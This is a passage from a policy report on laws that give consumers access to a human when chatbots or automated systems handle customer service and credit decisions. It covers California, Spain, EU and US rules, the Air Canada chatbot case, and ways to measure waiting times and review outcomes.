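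Staffing for peaks is the most concrete of the objections. Suppose a company normally gets 100 six-minute calls an hour and has 12 agents, who can handle 120. After a billing error, 300 customers call within an hour. At the end of that hour 180 are still waiting, and the last of them will wait 90 minutes. To keep that wait to 15 minutes, the company would have needed 24 agents during the peak, or 29 to keep it to three minutes. It cannot hire a dozen trained people for one hour, so it has to pay them on quiet days too or borrow them from other work.

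Appointments solve much of this problem. Once the peak has passed, the usual 12 agents can take 20 extra calls an hour, so they could call back all 180 customers in nine hours. The legislature added an appointment option to AB 1609, which is a reasonable compromise for most problems but not for urgent ones, such as a cancelled ticket at the airport gate. Spain's law has no such option for the first contact, although its 95% figure allows for some hours when customers wait too long.

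CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that also warned that the bill would raise costs, put more stress on employees and worsen service, and objected that it was not limited to paid services. InternetWorks, an industry group quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), predicted that time limits would push agents to value speed over solving the problem. This is a fair concern. Although the limits apply to waiting rather than to the length of a conversation, an agent who can see the queue will still feel pressure to hurry, and a reviewer in a hurry lacks one of the conditions for real authority.

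InternetWorks also objected that a free app, a subscription and an online marketplace would all face identical rules. The exemptions and the treatment of free services partly address this objection. InternetWorks argued that phone calls can be less secure than online tools when customers have to prove who they are or share documents. The final text addresses this by letting companies without a phone line continue without one, provided that customers can promptly reach an agent in another way.

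The group also warned that if a chatbot brings a duty to provide human agents, a company might drop the chatbot and offer static help pages instead. This concern still applies to the law as passed. Because the law exempts web forms and email, a company can also escape the 15-minute limit by moving its customers from chat to a form. In the frozen account example, the customer on the free plan got a web form and a reply after nine days.

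The objection that these rules burden small firms is weak in California, where the revenue threshold excludes them, although the Family Business Association of California opposed the bill. The objection is stronger in Spain, where the law covers even a village water company or a coach operator with ten employees because it provides a basic service. Only cooperatives and non-profit bodies with fewer than 250 workers get more flexible rules. Still, customers cannot easily switch to another water supplier, and a small company whose owner answers the phone may find a three-minute standard easy to meet.

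The bill was much weaker by September. The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show the time limit rising from five minutes to 15 and then being replaced by a good-faith effort requirement. Legislators removed a complaints process for customers who could not reach an agent, and later removed the attorney general's power to write regulations. They also added exemptions for hospitals and credit bureaus. The limit on total waiting time rose from 10 minutes in March to an hour.

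A smaller change, to the feature for requesting a person, may matter just as much. The June version required this feature to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law requires only a "simple" feature, and a company complies if its system responds to commonly understood commands. A chatbot that shows no button for a person but reacts to the word "agent" could comply, so the final wording seems to allow the first way of blocking access described above.

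Alongside the concessions, one amendment made the bill stricter. An early version penalised only companies with a "pattern or practice" of violations, but a single violation is now enough. The Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments by 58 votes to 18 on 31 August.

Supporters of the bill pointed to public frustration. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots answer routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, but describes customers stuck in "chatbot purgatory" with disputed debts or urgent health problems. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites a Data for Progress study in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating compared with live staff. It also cites a 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant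 immediately.

The consumer survey is weaker support for the law than it looks. A company ran it, and the company's chief executive reported the results in a business column. It also measured what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do on hold. Taken at face value, its figures count against the final 15-minute limit, because most customers would apparently have given up before the law required anyone to answer. Only 16% of those who preferred a person, about 13% of the whole sample, said they would wait 11 minutes or more.

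Under both laws, only a human agent counts towards compliance, even though an AI agent with the power to lift a freeze might help the customer more than a clerk who can only read out a notice. Some people in the industry think requiring access to a person is misplaced altogether. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI could already do everything a customer support agent could, without mistakes, which is an implausible standard for people or software.

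### Federal efforts in the United States

Three federal efforts since 2023 have sought to help customers reach a person, but none has created a general right to do so. The first was a CFPB report on bank chatbots, published in June 2023. It estimated that about 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Drawing partly on customers' complaints, it described people stuck in loops with no way to reach staff. It warned that banks could breach existing law if their chatbots failed to recognise a dispute or gave wrong information. The report created no new duties, so its effect depends on whether regulators are willing to enforce existing ones.

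President Biden's administration went further in August 2024 with a campaign against what it called customer service "doom loops". The CFPB planned a rule to let customers of financial companies reach a human by pressing a single button. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone and internet companies, began an inquiry into similar requirements. Neither agency had adopted such a rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

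In mid-2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. It would make agents disclose their location and whether they are AI, and transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. As its title suggests, the bill is at least as much about keeping jobs in the country as about helping customers. In a June 2026 analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

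For now, a US bank customer outside California has to rely on the bank's own policy, other state laws, or a regulator acting after a problem has occurred, as the CFPB did over the Californian benefit cards.

### The European Union

EU law gives consumers a right to reach a person in one sector, financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy bought online. Under Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, consumers can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice. After signing, the right continues only "in justified cases".

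A freeze that blocks a month's wages looks like a justified case. But the right appears in an article on explaining financial contracts to consumers, so the person who answers may only have to explain the terms. The customer would still need to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on national law to get the freeze itself reviewed.

Outside finance, the rules on reaching a person are patchier. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to give a phone number and an email address, and the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. Neither sets a time limit for reaching a person. Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions*, written before the latest proposal, noted that consumers had no general right covering all sectors to demand a human instead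 of a chatbot. According to A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, a right to speak to a human when making a complaint was already among the changes under discussion before the European Commission reviewed EU consumer law in 2024.

The Commission published its answer, the proposed Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The Austrian Social Democratic party reported that its MEP Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed a right to a human contact person as tangible progress for consumers (SPÖ, 2026). *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (Bergt, 2026) also carried a headline promising less deception and "more human service". Yet human contact is not prominent in the plan. The introduction to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists manipulative design, influencer marketing, personalisation, addictive design, pricing and contracts as the subjects of its new rules, but not human contact.

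The ban on manipulative design could also help customers who cannot reach a person. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would probably cover a chatbot that pretends to transfer a customer, but not an honest two-hour queue, because the queue deceives nobody.

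Enforcement would be much heavier than in California. According to the blog's summary, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned when national authorities handle a case together, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover when it acts. For a company with €500 million in worldwide turnover, a 6% fine would be €30 million.

An EU rule could also limit what Spain can require. The Commission wants a single regulation in place of 27 national versions, partly to stop member states from adding their own requirements. If the final act sets a weaker standard for human contact than Spain's three minutes and a supervisor, companies could argue that Spain may no longer demand more. Banks might be an exception, because the proposal still allows stricter national rules on financial services. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take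 positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force, so Spanish customers will be able to rely on their own law for some time before anyone can test that argument.

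## Recording a resolution and measuring access

The Spanish and Californian time limits cover how quickly a person answers, but not whether that person resolves the problem. Checking whether problems are resolved requires a record of each case and figures that include the people who never got through.

### Contacts, tickets and resolutions

A resolution is a decision on what the customer asked for. A logged contact shows only that the customer got in touch, and a closed ticket shows only that the company has stopped working on the request, perhaps because the chat timed out or the customer stopped replying. In the frozen account example, the bank could log five chats and close five tickets without anyone looking at the payslip.

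Contacts and tickets are easy to count because software records them automatically, but the counts can still be wrong. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, for a time counted each response from its automated phone system as a call, according to its inspector general's audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). A caller who asked the system three questions could therefore count as three calls. The agency changed its method in April 2025.

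The law can also count a closed ticket as a resolution. Spain's Law 10/2025, as published in the BOE, does not let a company close a case just because its own deadline has passed. But if a complaint is incomplete, the company can give the customer at least ten working days to complete it, and if the customer does not, the law treats the complaint as resolved. A complaint would then count as resolved even if the customer had overlooked an email asking for a missing document, although the company would have to prove that it had warned them.

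### What the record should contain

Someone who knows nothing about a case should be able to learn from the record what the customer wanted, who decided, and whether the decision took effect. For the frozen account, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | One number that the customer and every department use |
| Request | Customer says the blocked payment is wages from a new job (chat, Monday 09:10) |
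| Reaching a person | Customer asked at 09:12, agent answered at 09:40 |
| Decision under review | The fraud filter's freeze on Sunday evening |
| Evidence | Payslip, and the sender's name on the payment |
| Reviewer | Fraud analyst who can lift freezes and had no part in this one |
| Outcome and reasons | Freeze lifted, because the employer on the payslip sent the payment |
| Timing | Decision at 14:05, money available at 14:20 |
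| Next steps | Filter now accepts this employer; how to complain if the freeze returns |

The record needs both times in the "Timing" row because an analyst can lift a freeze that the filter then restores. To protect staff from harassment, the record can include the reviewer's role instead of their name, provided the bank can trace the role to a person. If software drafted the reasons, the bank should record that.

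The customer needs a copy of the record outside the app, in case they are locked out of it. The next employee who handles the case also needs to see the record, as does any ombudsman or auditor who checks the bank's work. The bank can reasonably hide the exact patterns that trigger its filter, because thieves could use them, and still tell the customer that the payslip settled the matter. The bank also needs to know customers' plans and languages to compare how it treats them, but it can store these details where the reviewer does not see them.

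### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The customer's own copy of a chat mattered in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the week. But Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page containing that rule.

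In February 2023, Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada had recorded the fault but still had not given Moffatt a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The screenshot established what the chatbot had written. For the fare, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's recollection that an employee had quoted about $380 per flight by phone, because the airline, which was best placed to know its own fares, offered no other figure. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, or any proof that Moffatt had accepted a $200 coupon it wanted to deduct.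 The tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The airline's missing records counted against it, but Moffatt first had to show what the chatbot had written, using a screenshot. A customer who had not saved the chat would have had a much weaker case, with only their memory to set against a web page that stated the correct policy. Even with the screenshot, Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision.

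### Why technical logs are not enough

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to automatically log events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Only remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a crowd, must also log who verified a result. A credit system's log could therefore contain the applicant's score and the time, but nothing about the employee who later rejected the applicant's objection.

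The logs are also not meant for the person the decision is about. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months and to tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. It does not give those people access to the logs. They could ask for their personal data under the GDPR, but a list of scores and timestamps would not explain why an analyst found a payslip unconvincing.

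An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for credit assessment and several other uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The bank's fraud filter would probably not be covered even then, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk credit category. Technical logs are still useful for checking a resolution record. If the bank claims that the customer waited 28 minutes for an agent, the chat system's timestamps can confirm it.

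### Complaint and error-resolution rules

Existing consumer rules require parts of the record described above. In Spain, a company must give the customer a reference key during the conversation, and the customer must be able to follow the case with that key alone. Suppliers of continuing services, such as electricity, may identify the customer and the complaint in another way. The customer can also get a receipt showing the content, date and time of the complaint. If the customer complains by phone or instant message and consents, the company must record the conversation and explain how to get the recording.

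The company's reply must answer every point and give precise reasons for any refusal, normally within 15 working days, or five days for billing disputes. These rules would have helped someone in Moffatt's position once they had complained, though not necessarily with the original chat. Their main weakness is that the company generally has to issue the receipt only if the customer asks. The reply also does not have to identify who made the decision.

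The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* require financial firms to acknowledge a complaint promptly in writing and normally send a final response within eight weeks. The response must accept the complaint, offer redress without accepting it, or reject it with reasons. It must also tell the customer about the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can review the case. If the firm is not ready after eight weeks, it must explain why and tell the customer that they can already go to the ombudsman, so it cannot block that route by delaying. Complaints about payment services have a shorter limit of 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances.

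The FCA's *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule* requires firms to keep a record of each complaint and of what they did to resolve it, usually for three years. It gives the customer no right to see this record. The customer gets the final response, which does not have to name the decision-maker either.

US rules on electronic payments do more to protect people while they wait. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that a bank generally has ten business days to investigate an alleged error. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 in some cases, but usually only if it credits the disputed amount to the customer while it investigates. If the bank finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing, and the customer can request the documents it relied on. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove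 that they did.

For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* requires the lender to acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Until then, the lender may not try to collect the disputed amount or report the customer as delinquent for withholding it. Lenders have a strong reason to keep good records, because a lender that fails to send the required explanation in time generally has to credit the disputed amount, even if the charge was correct.

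Some banks miss these deadlines. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks that took more than ten business days to investigate a payment error without providing the temporary credit.

The customer with the frozen account might get little help from these rules before the rent is due. In the US, the freeze does not clearly count as a payment error, because the wages arrived in full. A British customer could complain, but the bank could take three weeks to answer.

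### Measures of access

Regulators and companies can combine individual records into a few measures. Let *R* be the number of requests for a person to review a decision, *H* the number that reach a person, *D* the number that end in a logged decision by a human authority, and *C* the number in which that decision changes the outcome in the customer's favour.

- Share that reach a human = *H* / *R*
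- Share with a logged human decision = *D* / *R*
- Overturn rate = *C* / *D*
- Median wait = the time within which half of all *R* requests reach a person
- 95th-percentile wait = the time within which 95% of them do
- Gap between groups A and B = *p*A − *p*B, where *p* is the same share for each group

Suppose the bank gets 1,000 requests in a month, of which 800 reach a person and 500 end in a logged decision, with 150 of those decisions favouring the customer. Then 80% of requests reach a person, 50% end in a logged decision, and the overturn rate is 30% of logged decisions. Five calls about the same freeze should count as one request, or the customers who have to call most often will distort the results.

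When calculating waiting times, the company should also include requests that never reach a person, counting them as longer than any other wait. If more than 5% of requests never reach a person, there is no 95th-percentile wait, and the company should report those failures instead of a waiting time.

### Waits and missing callers

Spain's three-minute standard shows why the 95th percentile is useful. Suppose a company receives 100 requests for a person and answers 90 in one minute, five in 30 minutes and five in two hours. On the loose reading of the law, which ignores the slowest five, the average wait is (90 × 1 + 5 × 30) / 95, or about 2.5 minutes, and the company complies. The average for all 100 is 8.4 minutes. The median is also low, at one minute, but the 95th percentile is 30 minutes.

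The law requires an outside auditor to check that each published measurement is within 5% of its true value. This check would not solve the problem here, because a 5% error would put the average between 2.4 and 2.7 minutes, still under the limit. The auditor would also need to check which customers the company counted.

In September 2025, the Social Security Administration reported an average phone wait of seven minutes, but it counted callers who accepted the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited an average of 19 minutes, and those who accepted a callback waited about 62. Callbacks made up 23.8 million of the 33.1 million calls its staff handled that fiscal year. With the same mix in September, the average across both groups would have been about 50 minutes instead of seven. It makes sense to report the two waits separately, because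 a caller can do other things while waiting for a callback, but an hour's wait should not be counted as zero.

The average also left out about 25 million calls that ended without service that year. These included callbacks that staff had not made by the end of the day, which the agency cancelled instead of moving to the next morning. The inspector general recalculated the published figures and found them accurate under the agency's own definition. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the agency had removed callback waits from its public data that summer, and its head told lawmakers that it had changed the figures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

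The reported share of requests that reach a human also depends on which requests a company or agency counts. The US tax agency, the IRS, had a "Level of Service" of 73% on its main phone lines in the 2026 filing season, but its staff answered 21% of all calls, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). The higher figure leaves out other phone lines, calls sent to automated answers, and callers who hung up before joining a queue. The lower figure understates how well callers were served, since some will have got what they needed from a recording. On the line for people whose tax returns the IRS had frozen over suspected identity theft, staff answered 19% of 2.4 million calls.

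The best protection against selective counting is to define in advance what counts as a request and publish results for each line, including how many people gave up. An auditor with access to the raw phone and chat logs can then recalculate the figures using that definition.

Even an honestly measured target for one channel can make service worse in another. The IRS used to staff its phones so heavily that employees spent over a million hours a year waiting for calls while unanswered letters piled up. It has since lowered its phone targets modestly, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service credits this change with helping people whose cases depended on correspondence.

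SSA took a similar risk in July 2025, when it began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to its national phone line. Its reported average phone wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The inspector general did not audit the effect on the offices, but SSA later reported a shorter average office wait of 20.8 minutes in the fiscal year to April 2026, down from 23.4 a year earlier, although there were also fewer visitors. Measuring the time from a request to a decision, whatever channel the person used, would make it harder to hide delays by moving staff around.

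### Decisions and overturn rates

A company can raise its share of logged human decisions by having clerks enter "reviewed, no change" without reading the file. An independent reader can detect this by checking a random sample of records to see whether the reasons address the customer's evidence and whether the decision took effect.

Customer surveys are less useful if they leave out the people with the worst experience. In SSA's post-call survey, an average of 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take part. Spain bans satisfaction surveys before a case is resolved, so a company can't collect good ratings for friendly conversations that didn't resolve the problem.

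The overturn rate is the hardest measure to interpret. A low rate may mean the original decisions were sound, or that reviewers approve whatever the system decided. A high rate may mean the system makes many mistakes, or that only customers with very strong cases persist until a review. A company can lower the rate by settling the strongest complaints informally before they count as reviews, and raise it by counting a small goodwill payment as a decision in the customer's favour. The company should therefore include informal settlements in its figures and report partial concessions separately.

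Someone also has to check the decisions that reviewers upheld. Benton recommends that banks sample the payment disputes they have rejected and confirm that staff looked at all the relevant information and had enough evidence to reject each claim. If this check finds many wrong rejections, a low overturn rate suggests that reviewers are missing errors.

### Comparing two groups

A gap between two groups may be due to chance. Suppose a regulator tests a bank by contacting it 50 times as a free customer and 50 times as a premium customer, and reaches a person within 15 minutes on 35 of the free attempts and 40 of the premium ones. The success rates are 70% and 80%, but the margin of error on the gap is about 17 percentage points, so the bank might be treating both groups alike.

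The usual approximate formula for the number of contacts needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates the test should be able to tell apart. The significance level *α* is the risk of finding a gap when there is none, and the power, 1 − *β*, is the chance of finding a gap of that size when it exists. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. For success rates of 80% and 70%, the calculation is 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.1², or about 290 contacts per group. Smaller gaps require many more contacts. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 per group, while telling 80% from 60% takes about 80.

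The formula assumes that the contacts are independent. If the regulator makes all the free-plan calls during an outage and all the premium calls the next day, even thousands of contacts will not give a fair comparison. The testers should use the same problem and wording in both groups and assign the times at random. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With ten separate comparisons at 5% significance, the regulator has about a 40% chance of finding at least one gap even if none exists, so it should use a stricter threshold or repeat the test.

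Test contacts measure access to a person well, but a realistic frozen account with a real payslip behind it is hard to create. To compare decisions, a regulator would need the bank's own records, including those of customers who gave up. The bank might also recognise test accounts and serve them better, which is a reason to make them look ordinary and compare the results with real waiting times.

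A company can close a gap by making the better-served group wait longer, so it should publish each group's success rate alongside the gap. It can also hide a gap by combining the groups' results. British financial firms will find this harder from January 2027, when each firm must submit its own complaints data instead of combining it with that of other firms in its corporate group. According to the FCA's *PS25/19* (2025), firms will also have to report separately on complaints from customers they have identified as vulnerable, for example because of poor health or a recent life event. The FCA will publish data on firms with at least 500 complaints. A firm that fails to notice vulnerable customers could still look better than one that identifies them carefully, so the FCA would have to check firms' classifications as well as their totals.

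## Human review of automated credit decisions

Laws on credit refusals are older than those on chatbots, and their protections vary by jurisdiction. US federal law entitles a refused applicant to reasons and a way to correct their credit file. EU law now also entitles the applicant to have a person review the refusal.

Suppose someone applies online for a loan of 8,000 dollars or euros. The lender's software requests a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records and sells reports and scores. A model uses the file and the application to calculate a score of 560. The lender's cut-off is 620, so the software refuses the loan within seconds, without anyone at the lender reading the application.

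### Adverse action notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the reasons or explains how to get them. The reasons must be specific and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023). A lender cannot just write that the score was too low. Venable (2023) notes that the duty also covers existing customers, for example when a lender closes one customer's account.

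A lender can find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose the applicant has 70 fewer points than that average for repayment history, 10 fewer for existing debts and 20 more for length of credit history. The total is 60 points lower, and the notice should name repayment history first. This method works well when each factor adds a fixed number of points. In a complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so two reasonable methods can rank the reasons differently.

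The notice does not require anyone to read the applicant's reply. Regulation B comes closest to such a duty in its rule on credit history. If the applicant asks, a lender that uses credit history must consider information suggesting that the history misrepresents the applicant's creditworthiness. But the rule does not cover other factors, such as income, and it does not require a person to read the information or the lender to make a second decision.

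### Credit-file disputes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers errors in the file itself. If a refusal relies on a bureau's report, the lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute its contents. If the applicant disputes an entry, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if the applicant sends more information during that time. It passes the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, which must investigate too. The bureau has to correct or delete anything that turns out to be wrong or that it cannot verify. If the entry stays, the applicant can add a short statement to the file.

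The credit bureau's investigation covers only whether the applicant's file is accurate and complete. The bureau did not make the lending decision and cannot change it, and the lender does not have to reopen the application after a correction. The applicant can ask the bureau to send the correction to lenders that recently received the report, but will normally have to apply again.

Neither law gives a general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Some US lenders reconsider refusals on request, but they can stop doing so at any time.

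### The CFPB circulars on complex models

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the notice rules apply to complex models. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covers lenders whose models are too complex for them to explain. According to Venable's summary, the notice duties apply equally to these "black-box" models, so a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot identify the reasons for the refusals.

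Under the CFPB's 2023 circular, lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when none of the listed reasons is the true one (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). For instance, if a model marks an applicant down for their profession, ticking "income insufficient" would lead the applicant to try to fix the wrong problem.

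*CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (Mogilnicki and Stein, 2023) objects that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. Lenders have some grounds for complaint, since the regulator published a form and then warned them about using it. But Regulation B already required accurate reasons, and choosing a reason from the form's sample list does not make it accurate.

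The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The same day, it withdrew another circular and two bulletins on how thoroughly companies must investigate credit-file disputes. The withdrawals did not change the statutes or Regulation B. The regulation's official commentary, as quoted by CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if their connection to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". A lender with a black-box model therefore has the same duty as before, but less reason to expect the federal regulator to enforce it.

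### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado will soon provide for human review, which federal law lacks, though with a large qualification. Its 2024 AI law would have required an appeal with human review if "technically feasible", but it never took effect. After delays and a federal lawsuit, the state replaced it with a narrower law, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

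The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending as well as areas such as housing, jobs and public benefits. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, so a lender cannot avoid it merely by having an employee approve each refusal. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and explain the applicant's rights. A federal adverse action notice can meet this requirement if it includes the information the state requires.

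The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data, and for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in conducting such reviews
- know enough about the output, including its limitations and the main factors behind it
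- not default to the system's output.

This is close to the definition of a human authority, although it does not mention the reviewer's time or independence from the first decision. Its weakness is the phrase "commercially reasonable". Almost any lender is technically able to have an employee read a file, but many could argue that doing so for a small loan makes no commercial sense. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would set out factors for judging what is commercially reasonable. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a public hearing on 26 October, and the office must adopt final rules by 1 January.

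Business and consumer groups want opposite changes to the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and that the draft rules go too far. This reading omits half the statutory definition, including the reviewer's duties to consider the evidence and not to default to the system's output. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other groups in urging stronger rules.

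Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a lender 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if it can be fixed. The law exempts technologies used for fraud prevention, so it would probably not help the customer with the frozen account.

California rules that take effect on the same day require businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal for some automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules apply only if no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. They will also exclude much of consumer lending, because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy and credit-reporting laws already cover.

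### Whose decision it is: the SCHUFA ruling

An applicant who wants a review has to know which company made the decision. The credit bureau can argue that it only calculated a score, and the lender can argue that it only followed the score. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

A lender refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

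The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bureau would not owe one for a decision the lender made, and the lender usually could not explain how the score was calculated. National courts decide, as a question of fact, whether a lender draws strongly on a score. In the example, a lender that refuses everyone below 620 clearly does, but a lender whose employees weigh the score alongside other factors may not.

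The ruling lets the applicant demand human intervention from the bureau, but a reviewer there can only revise the score. If the score rises to 635, the applicant still has to persuade the lender to use it.

### What the applicant must be told

The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good, which made the refusal hard to understand, let alone contest.

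According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since few people could use it. It may be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. For example, "We would have approved the loan if your monthly income had been €150 higher" is more useful than a list of weights.

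Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs their interests against the applicant's and decides what to disclose. Member states also cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This protects applicants better than a blanket exemption would, but few people will go to court over something as small as a €10 phone contract.

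### Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives the applicant rights against the lender itself. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Under Article 18(8), whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain human intervention from the lender. This consists of rights to:

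1. a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
2. express a point of view
3. request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The word "involves" makes this right much broader than Article 22, because the applicant can ask for a review even if an employee took part in the refusal. The lender must also explain a score it bought from a bureau, so it needs a contract that requires the bureau to give it enough information to do so.

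When a lender refuses a loan, it must inform the applicant without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also say so and explain the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. Under Article 18, lenders also may not use social networks as a source of information or rely only on a person's credit history.

Even after human review, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so an applicant needs evidence rather than an appeal to sympathy. If the lender later finds that it made a mistake in the assessment, it cannot cancel the loan for that reason unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. This gives reviewers a reason to be careful, and may make them too careful.

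The directive does not set a deadline for the review, require a reviewer who took no part in the refusal, or require a record that the applicant can access. Lenders must document their procedures and the information they used, but they could send the applicant just a one-line letter confirming the refusal. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, considers the effectiveness of these rights debatable and expects that they may do little for consumers. Their effect will depend largely on what national laws add.

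### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). According to Open Banking Tracker's *CCD2 Explained*, an industry guide, 23 of the 27 missed the first deadline. Trade associations asked the European Commission to postpone the second date by a year.

Some countries adopted their laws in time for the second date. Belgium's parliament passed its law on 9 July, extending the country's credit rules to smaller loans and some deferred payments, according to CMS's *New European rules on consumer credit transposed into Belgian law*. Austria and Croatia began applying new laws on 20 November, according to Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) and Poslovni dnevnik's *Od 20. studenog na snazi će biti novi zakon o potrošačkom kreditiranju*.

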